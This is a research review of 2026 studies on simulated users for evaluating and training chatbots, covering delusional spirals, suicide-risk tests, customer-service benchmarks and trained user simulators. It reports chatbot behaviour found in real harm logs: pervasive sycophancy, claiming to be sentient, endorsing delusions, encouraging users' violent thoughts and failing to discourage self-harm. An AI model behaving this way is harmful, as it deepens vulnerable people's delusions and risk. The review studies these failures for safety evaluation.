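In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (March 2026) simulated long conversations with people who might be prone to delusional beliefs. They found 1,166 Reddit users who had each posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices or feeling unreal. For comparison, they selected people with similar writing habits from forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering. GPT-5 nano played each person, with five of that person's posts as examples and an instruction to reply in one to three sentences. The simulated users then talked with GPT-5 or one of two small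 open models for 34 turns.

To measure delusion-related language, the researchers collected 3,000 Reddit posts, half from each kind of forum, and trained a classifier on three quarters of them. It scores each message from 0 to 1, the estimated probability that the message belongs with posts from the first kind of forum. They also ran a version in which the assistant received the user's latest score before each reply. The table shows the average change in score per turn.

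| Assistant | Comparison users | Vulnerable users | Vulnerable users, assistant given the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.013 | +0.021 | −0.019 |
| Llama 8B | −0.014 | +0.018 | −0.019 |
| Qwen 8B | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.017 |

In one example, a simulated user believed that a website's moderators were secretly talking about him. Without the score, the assistant asked whether he had noticed other signs that they were watching him. With the score, it replied that it couldn't know the moderators' intentions and offered to explain how moderation usually works.

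The classifier may partly measure a message's subject rather than the writer's beliefs. Someone who writes that the world feels unreal may know that it is real, but the classifier's examples of delusion-related language came from forums where people describe this feeling. The simulator was also given the same five posts at every turn, so the score could have risen because the conversation was returning to their subject. Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge that topic may affect the score and that simulated users may reinforce themselves. They describe the conversations as stress tests and make no clinical claims.

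The last column is stronger evidence that the assistant's replies matter, because the same simulated people moved in the opposite direction when the replies changed. But it also gives a reason to doubt the simulation. Real delusions resist contrary evidence by definition, whereas these users' delusional language began to fade as soon as the assistant became more cautious. They may be changing their minds too readily, as some simulated users do in short debates.

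### What 19 people's chat logs contain

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected real conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of the participants came from a support group, and journalists referred others. The logs contain 391,562 messages, more than 20,000 per person on average, so a 34-turn simulation covers only a tiny part of such a history.

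A language model labelled each message for 28 features that the researchers had defined after reading the logs. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

These figures don't show how common such harm is, because the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. They also don't show that the chatbots caused the delusions, since a person who is already becoming delusional might bring those beliefs to a chatbot that agrees with everything.

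### Four influences that build up and fade

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested that explanation on almost the same set of messages. They reduced each message to a yes or no: does it endorse a delusion? Their model then predicts the next answer from four hidden quantities. These are the accumulated influence of the chatbot on the user, of the user on the chatbot, and of each on itself. Every quantity z starts each conversation at 0 and follows the rule

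new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + u)

where u counts the delusional messages that have just arrived from the source of the influence, and λ (lambda) sets how fast the influence fades. For the user's next message,

log-odds of a delusion = α + β₁ × (influence from chatbot) + β₂ × (influence from self)

The log-odds of a probability P are the logarithm of P/(1 − P). The constant α (alpha) gives the starting level, and each β (beta) sets the strength of one influence. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages. Both α and β vary from person to person.

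The table uses the average values. Its second column shows how much one delusional message multiplies the odds that the affected side's next message is also delusional. The half-life is the number of that side's turns it takes for the influence to halve. The last column shows the average amount each influence added to the log-odds over the real conversations.

| Influence | Immediate effect on the odds | Half-life (turns) | Average contribution |
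|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | × 3.5 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | × 1.7 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on self | × 2.1 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on self | × 2.6 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

For a user with average values, the chance of writing a delusional message starts at about 5%. One delusional message from the chatbot raises it to 8%, and it falls back to 6% a turn later if nothing else happens. When both sides have been writing delusional messages for a long time, the chance reaches about 72%, compared with about 51% without the chatbot's influence on the user. In this example, the user's own earlier messages account for most of the increase, but the chatbot adds substantially.

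To test whether the influence runs both ways, Mehta and colleagues fitted a second version of their model in which the chatbot does not influence the user, so it can echo the user's delusions but not strengthen them. The two-way version fitted significantly better, with a log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability the model gives the data) about 1,494 higher. But the data included about 181,000 user messages, so on average the two-way version gave each observed label a probability only about 0.8% higher. The evidence that chatbot messages help predict what users write next is strong, but they improve the prediction only slightly.

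Better prediction doesn't prove that the chatbots caused the change. The user and chatbot were developing a story together, and a turn in that story could make both of their next messages delusional. The labels may also exaggerate the connection. The language model that assigned them saw the three preceding messages, so it may have labelled a user's "yes, exactly" as delusional because of what the chatbot had just written. For about a third of the user messages it labelled as delusional, most human raters disagreed with the label.

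Despite these doubts, the model shows that a low-dimensional description can capture part of a real change in belief. It tracks four numbers per conversation, fewer than many preference vectors contain, and has a rule for how each one builds up and fades. But it can't write messages, and it doesn't represent what the delusion is about or how firmly the person believes it.

### Replaying real conversations

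In the two-way model, the chatbot's influence on itself makes the largest average contribution. Mehta and colleagues conclude that safety tests should also check whether an assistant can recover after it has endorsed a delusion. A test that always starts with a new conversation would not check this.

Such a test can use real transcripts instead of a simulated user. In *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a model receives part of a real conversation, up to one of the user's messages, and writes the next reply. The program scores the reply and discards it. For the next turn, the model receives the original transcript again, including the earlier chatbot's replies. The test contains 589 such histories from 18 people.

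Longer histories made some behaviour worse. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41% when the researchers included 350 earlier messages. GPT-5.4 showed delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, in 15.6% of scored replies, compared with 86% for the chatbots in the original transcripts. This comparison exaggerates the newer model's improvement, because the researchers had picked passages in which the original chatbots behaved badly. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, showed delusion-related behaviour in only 50% of its replies when it answered the same messages again.

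Replay uses real user messages, but they don't change when a different assistant gives different replies. If GPT-5.4 questions a delusion that GPT-4o endorsed, the next user message in the transcript still responds to GPT-4o.

### Checking simulated patients

Many safety tests therefore still use simulated users, and in some tests clinicians are asked to check the simulated users. VERA-MH tests how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) reports that early versions of its simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time, described their state of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers changed the instructions to discourage this.

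Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had clinicians read 90 conversations from an early version. The clinicians rated realism from 1 to 5, with a median of 4 for how the simulated users presented their problems and 3 for how they communicated. Their judgement of suicide risk matched the level in the prompt 72% of the time, and when it didn't, they nearly always judged the risk to be lower.

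The raters were much less likely to recognise how openly the simulated user was supposed to disclose that risk. Their ratings matched the prompt in only 36.5% of cases, compared with about a third expected from guessing among the three levels. People who hint at suicidal thoughts are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise, so a chatbot could pass the test partly because its simulated users were more open than intended.

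In other studies, experts interviewed the simulated patients. For *SimAI* (2026), 30 mental-health professionals and trainees each wrote a patient profile, then spent 15 minutes interviewing each of four simulators that played the patient. The best simulator averaged 4.6 out of 5 for authenticity. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), two psychology experts preferred patients built from structured profiles to ones given only the raw case notes. The study notes that this preference does not show that the simulated patients are equivalent to real ones.

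Such ratings test whether a patient is believable at one moment, or for a quarter of an hour. They can't show whether the patient would get better or worse at a realistic rate, or for realistic reasons. For example, *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) based 30 simulated people on 40 published cases and ran each through pairs of 16-turn conversations. Both conversations in a pair had the same level of distress at each turn, but only one included a delusion.

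Two raters with training in clinical psychology judged a sample of the simulated users' messages one at a time. They agreed closely with the intended level of distress (a kappa of 0.81) and moderately with whether the message was meant to be delusional (0.57). But a script set the level of distress at each turn, however well the assistant replied. In one version, the user went from no distress to mild distress, moderate distress, and then moderate distress with thoughts of harm, spending four turns at each stage. Because the raters saw only single messages, they could have given the same scores if the script had run backwards.

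The study's main finding is about the assistants, so the script doesn't undermine it. In the final phase, the small open model OLMo-3-7B directed users towards help in 37% of turns without a delusion and 8% of turns with one. When asked, it recognised distress about equally well in both. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns. Comparing conversations with and without a delusion is fair because both follow the same course of distress. But the study can't show whether OLMo's replies would have made a real person worse, since they could not affect the simulated person's decline.

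### Is it right to simulate vulnerable people?

The main argument for simulation is ethical. To prove that a chatbot strengthens delusions, researchers would have to randomly assign people to one that endorses delusions, which Mehta and colleagues rule out as unethical. Belli and colleagues also object to hiring people to pretend to be at risk, because it raises ethical questions and is too expensive to repeat for every new model. Transcripts of real conversations can be replayed, but they exist only for people who have already suffered harm and agreed to share them.

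Simulation is most convincing when the assistant's reply is harmful in itself. If an assistant encourages self-harm in reply to a believable message, it has failed, whether or not a real person wrote the message. Developers need only realistic messages to find such failures, so they can find them before anyone is hurt. Finding no failures is weaker evidence that the assistant is safe, because the simulated users may not include the kind of person it would harm.

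Simulated users are harder to justify as a measure of the harm itself, or of a safeguard's benefit. Shimgekar and colleagues showed that an assistant writes more cautious replies when it receives a score for delusional language, which anyone can check by reading the replies. The simulated users' scores also fell, but that is weak evidence that the replies would calm a real person. Researchers could test this in people without encouraging anyone's delusions, by comparing an ordinary assistant with one that has the safeguard, under clinical supervision.

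## Do results with simulated users carry over to real people?

Tests with simulated users can rank assistants roughly as real people would, but they poorly predict how often an assistant will succeed. There is less evidence on training with simulated users. In the main controlled experiment, people preferred an assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on human messages, while training with a prompted simulator made no detectable difference. Researchers call the difference between results in simulation and in reality the sim-to-real gap, a term borrowed from robotics.

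### A customer-service test with a simulated customer

Much of the evidence comes from τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a 2024 test of customer-service assistants with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, a language model plays a customer and follows written instructions, such as returning one item and exchanging another. The assistant has to find out what the customer wants, follow the company's policies and update a database. A program then compares the final database with the expected one and records success or failure. Chen points out that any bias in the simulated customer also affects the published rankings of assistants.

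### Replacing the simulated customer with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, published in March 2026, 451 people in the United States played the customers instead. The assistant (GPT-5.2) and the tasks stayed the same. Three separate groups of participants each covered all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. Each person read the customer's instructions, chatted with the assistant and then rated it in a survey. The researchers also had 31 language models play the same customers.

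They summarised the results in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores:

index = (style + information + clarification + reaction to errors + outcomes + ratings) / 6

The first four scores compare behaviour. Each is an average over several measures, and the score for one measure is

100 × 2 × (smaller value) / (sum of the two values)

For example, GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages, and people used them in 15.3%. Twice 15.3, divided by the sum of the two percentages, is 0.48, which gives a score of 48. The outcome score is 100 minus the average gap, in percentage points, between the assistant's success rates with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty. The ratings score is 100 minus the average disagreement with people's survey answers, as a percentage of the scale.

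| Who played the customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Outcomes | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
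| UserLM-8b | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 89.9 | 75.1 | 61.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

The first row compares the groups of participants with one another, so 92.7 is a realistic ceiling. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models, at 76.0. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had one of the lowest indices, had an outcome score equal to that of another group of participants. A developer who only wanted to predict success rates would do better to choose a simulator by its outcome score than by its index.

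### How simulated customers make the test easier

Simulated customers wrote much more than people did. Of the messages people wrote, 29% had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of those from customers simulated by GPT-4o. The simulated customers also gave information sooner. In one task, a person returning an air purifier answered a request for identification with just a name and a postcode, and took eight messages to finish. GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in three messages.

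The simulators also did not match how certain real customers sound. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people did. UserLM-8b expressed it in only 3.0% and used words of certainty about ten times as often as people did.

The fourth difference was in how customers react when something goes wrong. When the assistant opened the wrong flight booking, one person kept writing that it was the wrong reservation, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested going ahead with something else. However, the researchers counted accusing or emotional words in all messages, not only those that followed an error, so their score also reflects how irritable customers sound in general.

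GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. Its success rate was higher when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, reaching 77.8%. The researchers conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode" for the assistant because they cooperate and volunteer the information it needs.

The success rates depend on τ-bench's database check, whose results often differed from the participants' judgments. Participants judged the assistant successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check had marked as failures. In a third of those it had marked as successes, they thought the assistant had failed or only partly succeeded. Some participants may have been mistaken, since they couldn't compare the database with the expected result. The check may also have been wrong in some cases, because some of the benchmark's expected results are known to be faulty. GPT-5.1's ratings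 weren't a good substitute for people's either. It rated the assistant as more human-like than the participants did, by 55% of the scale.

The researchers tried to make GPT-5 mini behave less like an assistant on 50 tasks by asking it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and emotional language became rarer when it should have become more common. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This shows that correcting one habit can make others worse, though one prompt on 50 tasks can't show that prompting never works.

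### Do stronger models simulate people better?

On τ-bench too, a model's general ability poorly predicted how closely it resembled people. Newer OpenAI models scored higher, with GPT-3.5 Turbo at 62.1, GPT-4o at 71.2 and GPT-5.1 at 73.5. But Google's older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 61.7. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below both Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 66.0 and Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, at 69.5.

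These rankings don't seem to depend much on the assistant. The order stayed much the same when the researchers retested five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant. But they compared those simulators with people who had talked to GPT-5.2, so the test doesn't show how people would have behaved with Gemini.

A stronger simulator can also make the same assistant score higher. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the assistant on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. GPT-4o succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The newer model might be better at following its instructions for playing the customer, or it might have seen the tasks in its training data. Either way, success rates from tests with different simulators can't be compared directly.

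### Unequal errors across groups of people

Seshadri and colleagues then tested whether simulated customers represent some people better than others. They chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. They had set the levels by running every task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and assistant and counting the successes. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each played the customer in four of the 18 tasks, again with GPT-4o as the assistant.

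The US participants described themselves as either White speakers of standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Most groups had about 40 people. The error in the table is the average gap between success with simulated customers and success with real customers across the six levels.

| Participants | Success rate | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, standard English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
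| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, standard English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The assistant's success rate with simulated customers averaged 50% because of how the tasks were chosen. Its average with speakers of standard English was almost exactly the same, but only because the simulation's overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. With all US participants, the assistant succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three runs out of five.

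Chance explains part of the first discrepancy. An assistant with a 20% chance of completing a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). So the assistant probably failed some of the tasks labelled impossible by bad luck, and would have done better on them in a second attempt with the same simulator. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%, although each level contained only three tasks.

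This explanation can't account for the differences between groups, because every group was compared with the same simulated results. The gap between speakers of AAVE and standard English remained significant after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, but its size there is uncertain because only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. Success did not differ significantly between countries. With AAVE speakers, the assistant more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item. A test with one default simulated customer would not reveal that the assistant served AAVE speakers worse.

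Testing with simulated customers might also lead developers to fix the wrong problems. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who was responsible. With simulated customers, the assistant alone was at fault in 48.9% of failures and the customer in 40.0%. With people, the assistant was at fault in 24.5% and the customer in 62.2%, often because the person had been ambiguous or had followed only part of the instructions.

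This last point is also a weakness of both human studies. Participants can fail the task by overlooking a line in the instructions, a mistake real customers can't make. Some of the gap between people and simulated customers may therefore exist because the participants were playing a role. The March study reduced this problem by discarding conversations in which, according to a language model, the participant had played the role badly, but this may also have removed some carelessness that real customers would show. Chen's study avoided the problem because its customers were real.

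### When simulated users rate assistants as people do

The evidence for simulated users is more favourable for deciding which of two assistants is better than for predicting a success rate, which is harder. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 paid participants and nine assistants. Participants chose either a maths problem to work through with the assistant as tutor or a topic to write a document about with its help, then rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

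GPT-4o then played each user, and another copy of GPT-4o rated the conversations. The researchers averaged the ratings for every combination of assistant and level of difficulty (or type of document), which gave 27 averages for each task. They measured agreement by the rank correlation between the simulated and human averages, which is 1 when the 27 combinations have the same order in both.

With a plain prompt that asked for reasoning before each message, the correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. Adding a user profile raised it to 0.77 and 0.70. The most useful profile for tutoring described how the student interacted, such as how often they asked for clarification. For documents, it also included the user's preferences and writing style. Each simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5 to $6.50 for a human one.

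For tutoring, these correlations are close to the best the method could achieve. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents, so much of the remaining disagreement in tutoring may come from the rater rather than the simulated student. Among pairs of participants who had written about the same topic with the same assistant, 42% gave ratings more than one point apart. Averaging hides this variation between people, so a high correlation doesn't mean the simulator can predict one person's rating.

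Results are likely to be somewhat weaker in practice, for two reasons. Dou and colleagues tried ten versions of the simulator and, for each task, reported the one that did best on the same data. They also built each profile from the real conversation the simulator would replay. If a user complained because the assistant was poor, the profile might describe someone who complains, and the simulated user would then complain about the same assistant. Zhou and colleagues later showed that this kind of profile can distort comparisons. When they deliberately introduced this fault, simulated users kept criticising assistants that had met all their requirements, and the resulting ranking of assistants moved further from the reference.

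The general approach nevertheless did well in their independent comparison. They had six simulators replay 351 real work sessions with nine assistants, then compared each simulator's ranking of the assistants with one based on real users' reactions. The method from *SimulatorArena*, now using GPT-5 mini, had a rank agreement of 0.67, meaning it ordered 30 of the 36 pairs of assistants correctly. A simulator using the newer Claude Sonnet 5 stayed closer to real users' behaviour but scored only 0.44, or 26 pairs.

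One of their examples suggests how a believable simulated user can still fail to tell good assistants from bad ones. The user wanted a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One assistant delivered the image files, and another only wrote prompts for generating them elsewhere. The user called both results perfect.

Rankings are easier to reproduce when the assistants differ a lot. In *PRISM-X*, simulated users also ranked four assistants much as people did. A developer choosing between two versions of one assistant is usually comparing systems that differ less than those in these tests. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends comparing assistants broadly with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

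### Training assistants on different simulators

An assistant may learn the wrong things from a simulator even if that simulator ranks assistants correctly. Suh and colleagues tested this in May 2026 by training copies of one assistant, Qwen 2.5 3B, with different simulated users. They kept the reward, judges and training method the same for every copy.

All the simulators used the larger Qwen 2.5 14B. The first was prompted to play a user throughout. The second took its opening message from a real conversation, and the third also received a randomly chosen persona. The fourth was fine-tuned on the users' side of WildChat, much as UserLM was, and also started from real opening messages. In each training run, the assistant held on the order of 100,000 simulated conversations of up to five turns. Two language models scored each conversation on how well the assistant served the user's intent.

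The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with the help of two assistants. Both answered each message, the participant chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from there for at least five turns.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the prompted simulator vs. untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
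| Trained on the fine-tuned simulator vs. untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained on the fine-tuned vs. on the prompted simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

"Untrained" means without the extra training on simulated conversations. Participants often described the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and better at taking the conversation into account, though some found its writing too long or too literary. Participants liked the thorough drafts from the assistant trained on the prompted simulator, but often found its writing stiff and full of bullet points.

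The human study compared only the first and fourth simulators, which differ in both their opening and later messages. An automatic test using WildBench separates the effect of the opening messages from that of the later ones. WildBench has 1,024 requests from real conversations, each with a checklist of about 11 requirements for a good answer.

| Assistant trained on | Requirements met |
|---|---|
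| No simulator | 51.1% |
| Prompted simulator | 53.6% |
| Prompted, with real openings | 56.6% |
| Prompted, with real openings and personas | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, with real openings | 61.5% |

The first prompted simulator is 7.9 points behind the fine-tuned one. Starting conversations with real messages closes 3 points of that gap and adding personas closes another 1.1, which leaves 3.8 points for fine-tuning. A developer who can't fine-tune a simulator could therefore get part of the benefit from real opening messages alone.

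Larger prompted simulators didn't produce a statistically significant improvement in assistants. Replacing Qwen 2.5 14B with the stronger Qwen3 32B, with real openings and personas in both cases, raised the score from 57.7% to 59.2%. Larger fine-tuned simulators did help, raising the score from 60.7% with 7 billion parameters to 64.8% with 32 billion. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger prompted model writes more fluently but no more like a typical person, whereas a larger model learns more from human messages when fine-tuned on them.

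### Testing an assistant on an unfamiliar simulator

Suh and colleagues tested whether the assistants had adapted only to one simulated user by pairing each assistant with simulators that were not used in its training. The table shows the judges' average scores, from 0 to 100. The last row uses a second fine-tuned simulator, which was trained on later conversations with other assistants and was not used to train any of the tested assistants.

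| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained on prompted | Trained on fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants look equally good when tested with the prompted simulator. Only the fine-tuned simulators show that one of them is about 10 points better. The human study also found this difference, but the usual practice of testing an assistant on the simulator that trained it would have hidden it. Testing on a different simulator costs far less than recruiting people and can at least rule out some false improvements.

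### How large is the benefit?

A 57% win rate is a modest advantage, and the human study may have tested a favourable case because it covered only writing. On WildBench, the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator had its largest lead in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and no significant lead in maths or programming. This is plausible because understanding the user better does not correct errors in calculation.

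Suh and colleagues also trained each version of the assistant only once from a given starting model, so their intervals account for variation between participants but not between training runs. WildBench may also favour the fine-tuned simulator, because it draws on the same collection of conversations as that simulator's training data, though not on the same conversations. This is less of a concern for the human study, which used new participants.

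Naous and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from fine-tuning the simulator in a similar experiment in October 2026. They trained an even smaller assistant, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with simulators of 4 billion parameters, and every conversation began with a real opening. The assistant met 28.8% of WildBench's requirements before training. When the same outside judge supplied the reward, it met 39.8% after training with a prompted simulator and 40.6% after training with a fine-tuned one. This 0.8-point difference is about as large as the variation between repeated tests of one assistant. In the closest comparison from Suh and colleagues' results, the difference was 4.9 points. The two experiments used different models, judges and ways of assigning rewards, and it isn't clear which of these reduced the benefit. Nobody tested Naous and colleagues' assistants with people.

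Fine-tuned simulators have another weakness when used to train an assistant. They learned from people's reactions to particular assistants. As the new assistant changes during training, it may start to write replies unlike any in the simulator's data, and the simulator could then react unrealistically. Suh and colleagues propose starting each simulated conversation partway through a real one and continuing for only a few turns, which would limit how much errors build up. But an assistant trained on such short stretches might not learn that a clarifying question can help several turns later.

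### Why do fine-tuned simulators score poorly on τ-bench?

These training results seem to conflict with the User-Sim Index. All four specialised simulators in the τ-bench comparison scored well below the best prompted ones: 67.2 for CoSER-8B, 62.0 for UserLM-8b, 59.8 for HumanLike-7B and 46.9 for HumanLM-opinion. If fine-tuning makes simulated users more realistic, we might expect the specialised simulators to score highest.

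Part of the answer is that specialised simulators are built to do different things. CoSER was trained on characters from literature, and HumanLM is designed to match a user's hidden states. Only UserLM closely resembles the simulator that Suh and colleagues used, and it did no worse on the index than Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4. However, a prompted Qwen 2.5 7B, the model most similar to their prompted simulator, scored 7.5 points higher than UserLM.

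The tasks also differ in what the simulator has to do. A WildChat user starts with a general aim, which UserLM receives as one sentence. On τ-bench, the simulator has to remember a customer's name, order numbers, preferences and sometimes a second choice, and reveal each at the right time. UserLM was not trained on such instructions, and it sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. Suh and colleagues expect their own simulator to struggle on τ-bench for similar reasons.

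On τ-bench, the assistant succeeded less often with each of the four specialised simulators than with people. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) attributes the lower success rates in UserLM's original tests to more realistic users. Because τ-bench has a human success rate for comparison, the lower rates there look more like another error. The researchers attribute them to the simulators' limited ability to follow complex instructions.

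The two measures also depend on different qualities. The index measures how closely a simulator's average behaviour, including its use of dashes, matches people's, while training depends on whether the assistant meets situations that prepare it for real users. A simulator can get many averages wrong and still provide useful practice if its users are hard to please in realistic ways. UserLM's scores are consistent with this, as it had the third-highest score of 31 models for reaction to errors but one of the lowest for how it gave information. Similarly, in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, a trained simulator called MIMESIS-9B matched the general behaviour of real users fairly well but was the worst of the six simulators at staying true to individual users and at ranking assistants.

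An experiment that kept the task the same could settle the question. Researchers would fine-tune a simulator on real customer-service conversations, train one assistant with it and another with a prompted simulator, and test both with new customers. The 495 human conversations on τ-bench could provide a start, but the researchers who collected them kept them out of training so they could still serve as a fair test.

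### Which models do these results cover?

Most of the evidence concerns older or smaller models. *SimulatorArena* collected human ratings of 2024 assistants, and Seshadri and colleagues paired people with only one assistant, GPT-4o. The March study used a stronger assistant, GPT-5.2, but its newest simulators were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models may follow an instruction to be terse or impatient more accurately. The uneven results across model families and Claude Sonnet 5's middling ranking agreement are reasons to check this before relying on it.

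The training results are harder to generalize, because both experiments used assistants with at most 3 billion parameters. Models that small have a lot to learn about holding a conversation, so even an unrealistic simulator might improve them. A leading assistant already handles cooperative users well, so it might benefit only from a simulator that is difficult in the ways people are. It might also be better at finding and exploiting a simulator's peculiarities. No published comparison of simulators has yet trained an assistant of that strength and tested it with people.

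## Does an explicit hidden state make simulated users more realistic?

Writing down a hidden state before each message makes some simulated users behave more like real ones, but the gains are modest and uneven. There is little evidence that these states match what people think or feel, because researchers nearly always infer them from what people wrote.

An ordinary language-model simulator keeps no separate record of the user's beliefs or mood. Moore and colleagues' Bayesian network and the goal trackers used in customer-service tests add such a record outside the model. Several methods from 2026 have a language model write the state itself, usually just before the message:

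P(state, message | history) = P(state | history) × P(message | state, history)

The hidden state may consist of sentences, ratings or a description from a specially trained model. Some designers prompt the language model to produce this state, and others train it to do so.

### Six dimensions of a reply

A model fine-tuned on users' messages may copy their phrases or their fondness for emojis and still take the wrong side. For example, someone who dislikes a policy might write "bad idea" or, sarcastically, "what a promising start", and the model may learn the cheerful phrase but miss the dislike. HumanLM, a trained simulator that writes its state in sentences, addresses this weakness. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HUMANLM*, found that fine-tuned models imitated people's tone well but frequently expressed the opposite opinion. Their replies averaged 6.5 out of 100 for matching the points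 in real replies, compared with 9.5 for the same model without fine-tuning.

HumanLM starts from that model, Qwen3-8B, and learns both to reply and to describe the user on six dimensions. The last two columns of the table give scores from 0 to 100 for how well simulated replies matched real ones on each dimension in chats with assistants. The comparison model received rewards only for complete replies.

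| Dimension | What the model has to state | Reply rewards only | HumanLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | A general assumption about people or the world | 14.8 | 13.3 |
| Goal | What the user is trying to do with the message | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| Emotion | A feeling, its strength and its target | 15.1 | 12.8 |
| Value | What the user thinks should matter | 11.8 | 10.7 |
| Stance | Agreement or disagreement with something specific | 5.4 | 6.1 |
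| Communication | The tone and structure of the message | 12.5 | 13.2 |

During training, the model writes several versions of the user's state on one dimension, such as stance. A judge model reads them side by side and compares them with the real reply. It picks out one to three key points in that reply and gives each version a match between 0 and 1 for every point. The average match is the coverage C. The judge also sets a penalty P for claims that the reply doesn't support, and the reward is

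score = max(0, min(1, C − P))

Reinforcement learning then makes the higher-scoring versions more likely. The model also practises complete replies, which the judge scores in the same way.

Scoring the dimensions separately gives the model clearer feedback. Suppose a real reply expresses sympathy for wildfire victims, opposition to a policy, and sarcasm. A simulated reply with only the sympathy and another with only the sarcasm would both have a coverage of 1/3. Coverage alone wouldn't show which part the model got right, but a separate score for emotion would.

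Wu and colleagues tested HumanLM on news comments, book reviews, personal dilemmas, political blogs, emails and chats with assistants. It beat the best alternative on all six, by 16.3% on average. But this is a relative gain on very low scores. HumanLM averaged 13.2 out of 100, and the strongest alternative overall averaged 10.4. In chats with assistants, the scores were 6.08 and 5.83. (The chat data had no user profiles, which made that task harder.)

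HumanLM's state scores in the table are also mixed, slightly better on goal, stance and communication but worse on belief, emotion and value. It had the highest average state score on the other five collections, so explicit training on states helped least in the setting that most resembles a conversation with an assistant.

Wu and colleagues also had 111 people reply to a Reddit post about a personal conflict and compare their reply with three simulated ones. HumanLM wrote the most similar reply for 41.4% of participants, compared with 30.6% for the untrained model and 27.9% for a model trained with reply rewards only. Participants also described the stance, emotion, belief, value and goal behind their own reply. The published results cover only how similar and how human the simulated replies seemed, so they don't directly test whether HumanLM's states matched those descriptions.

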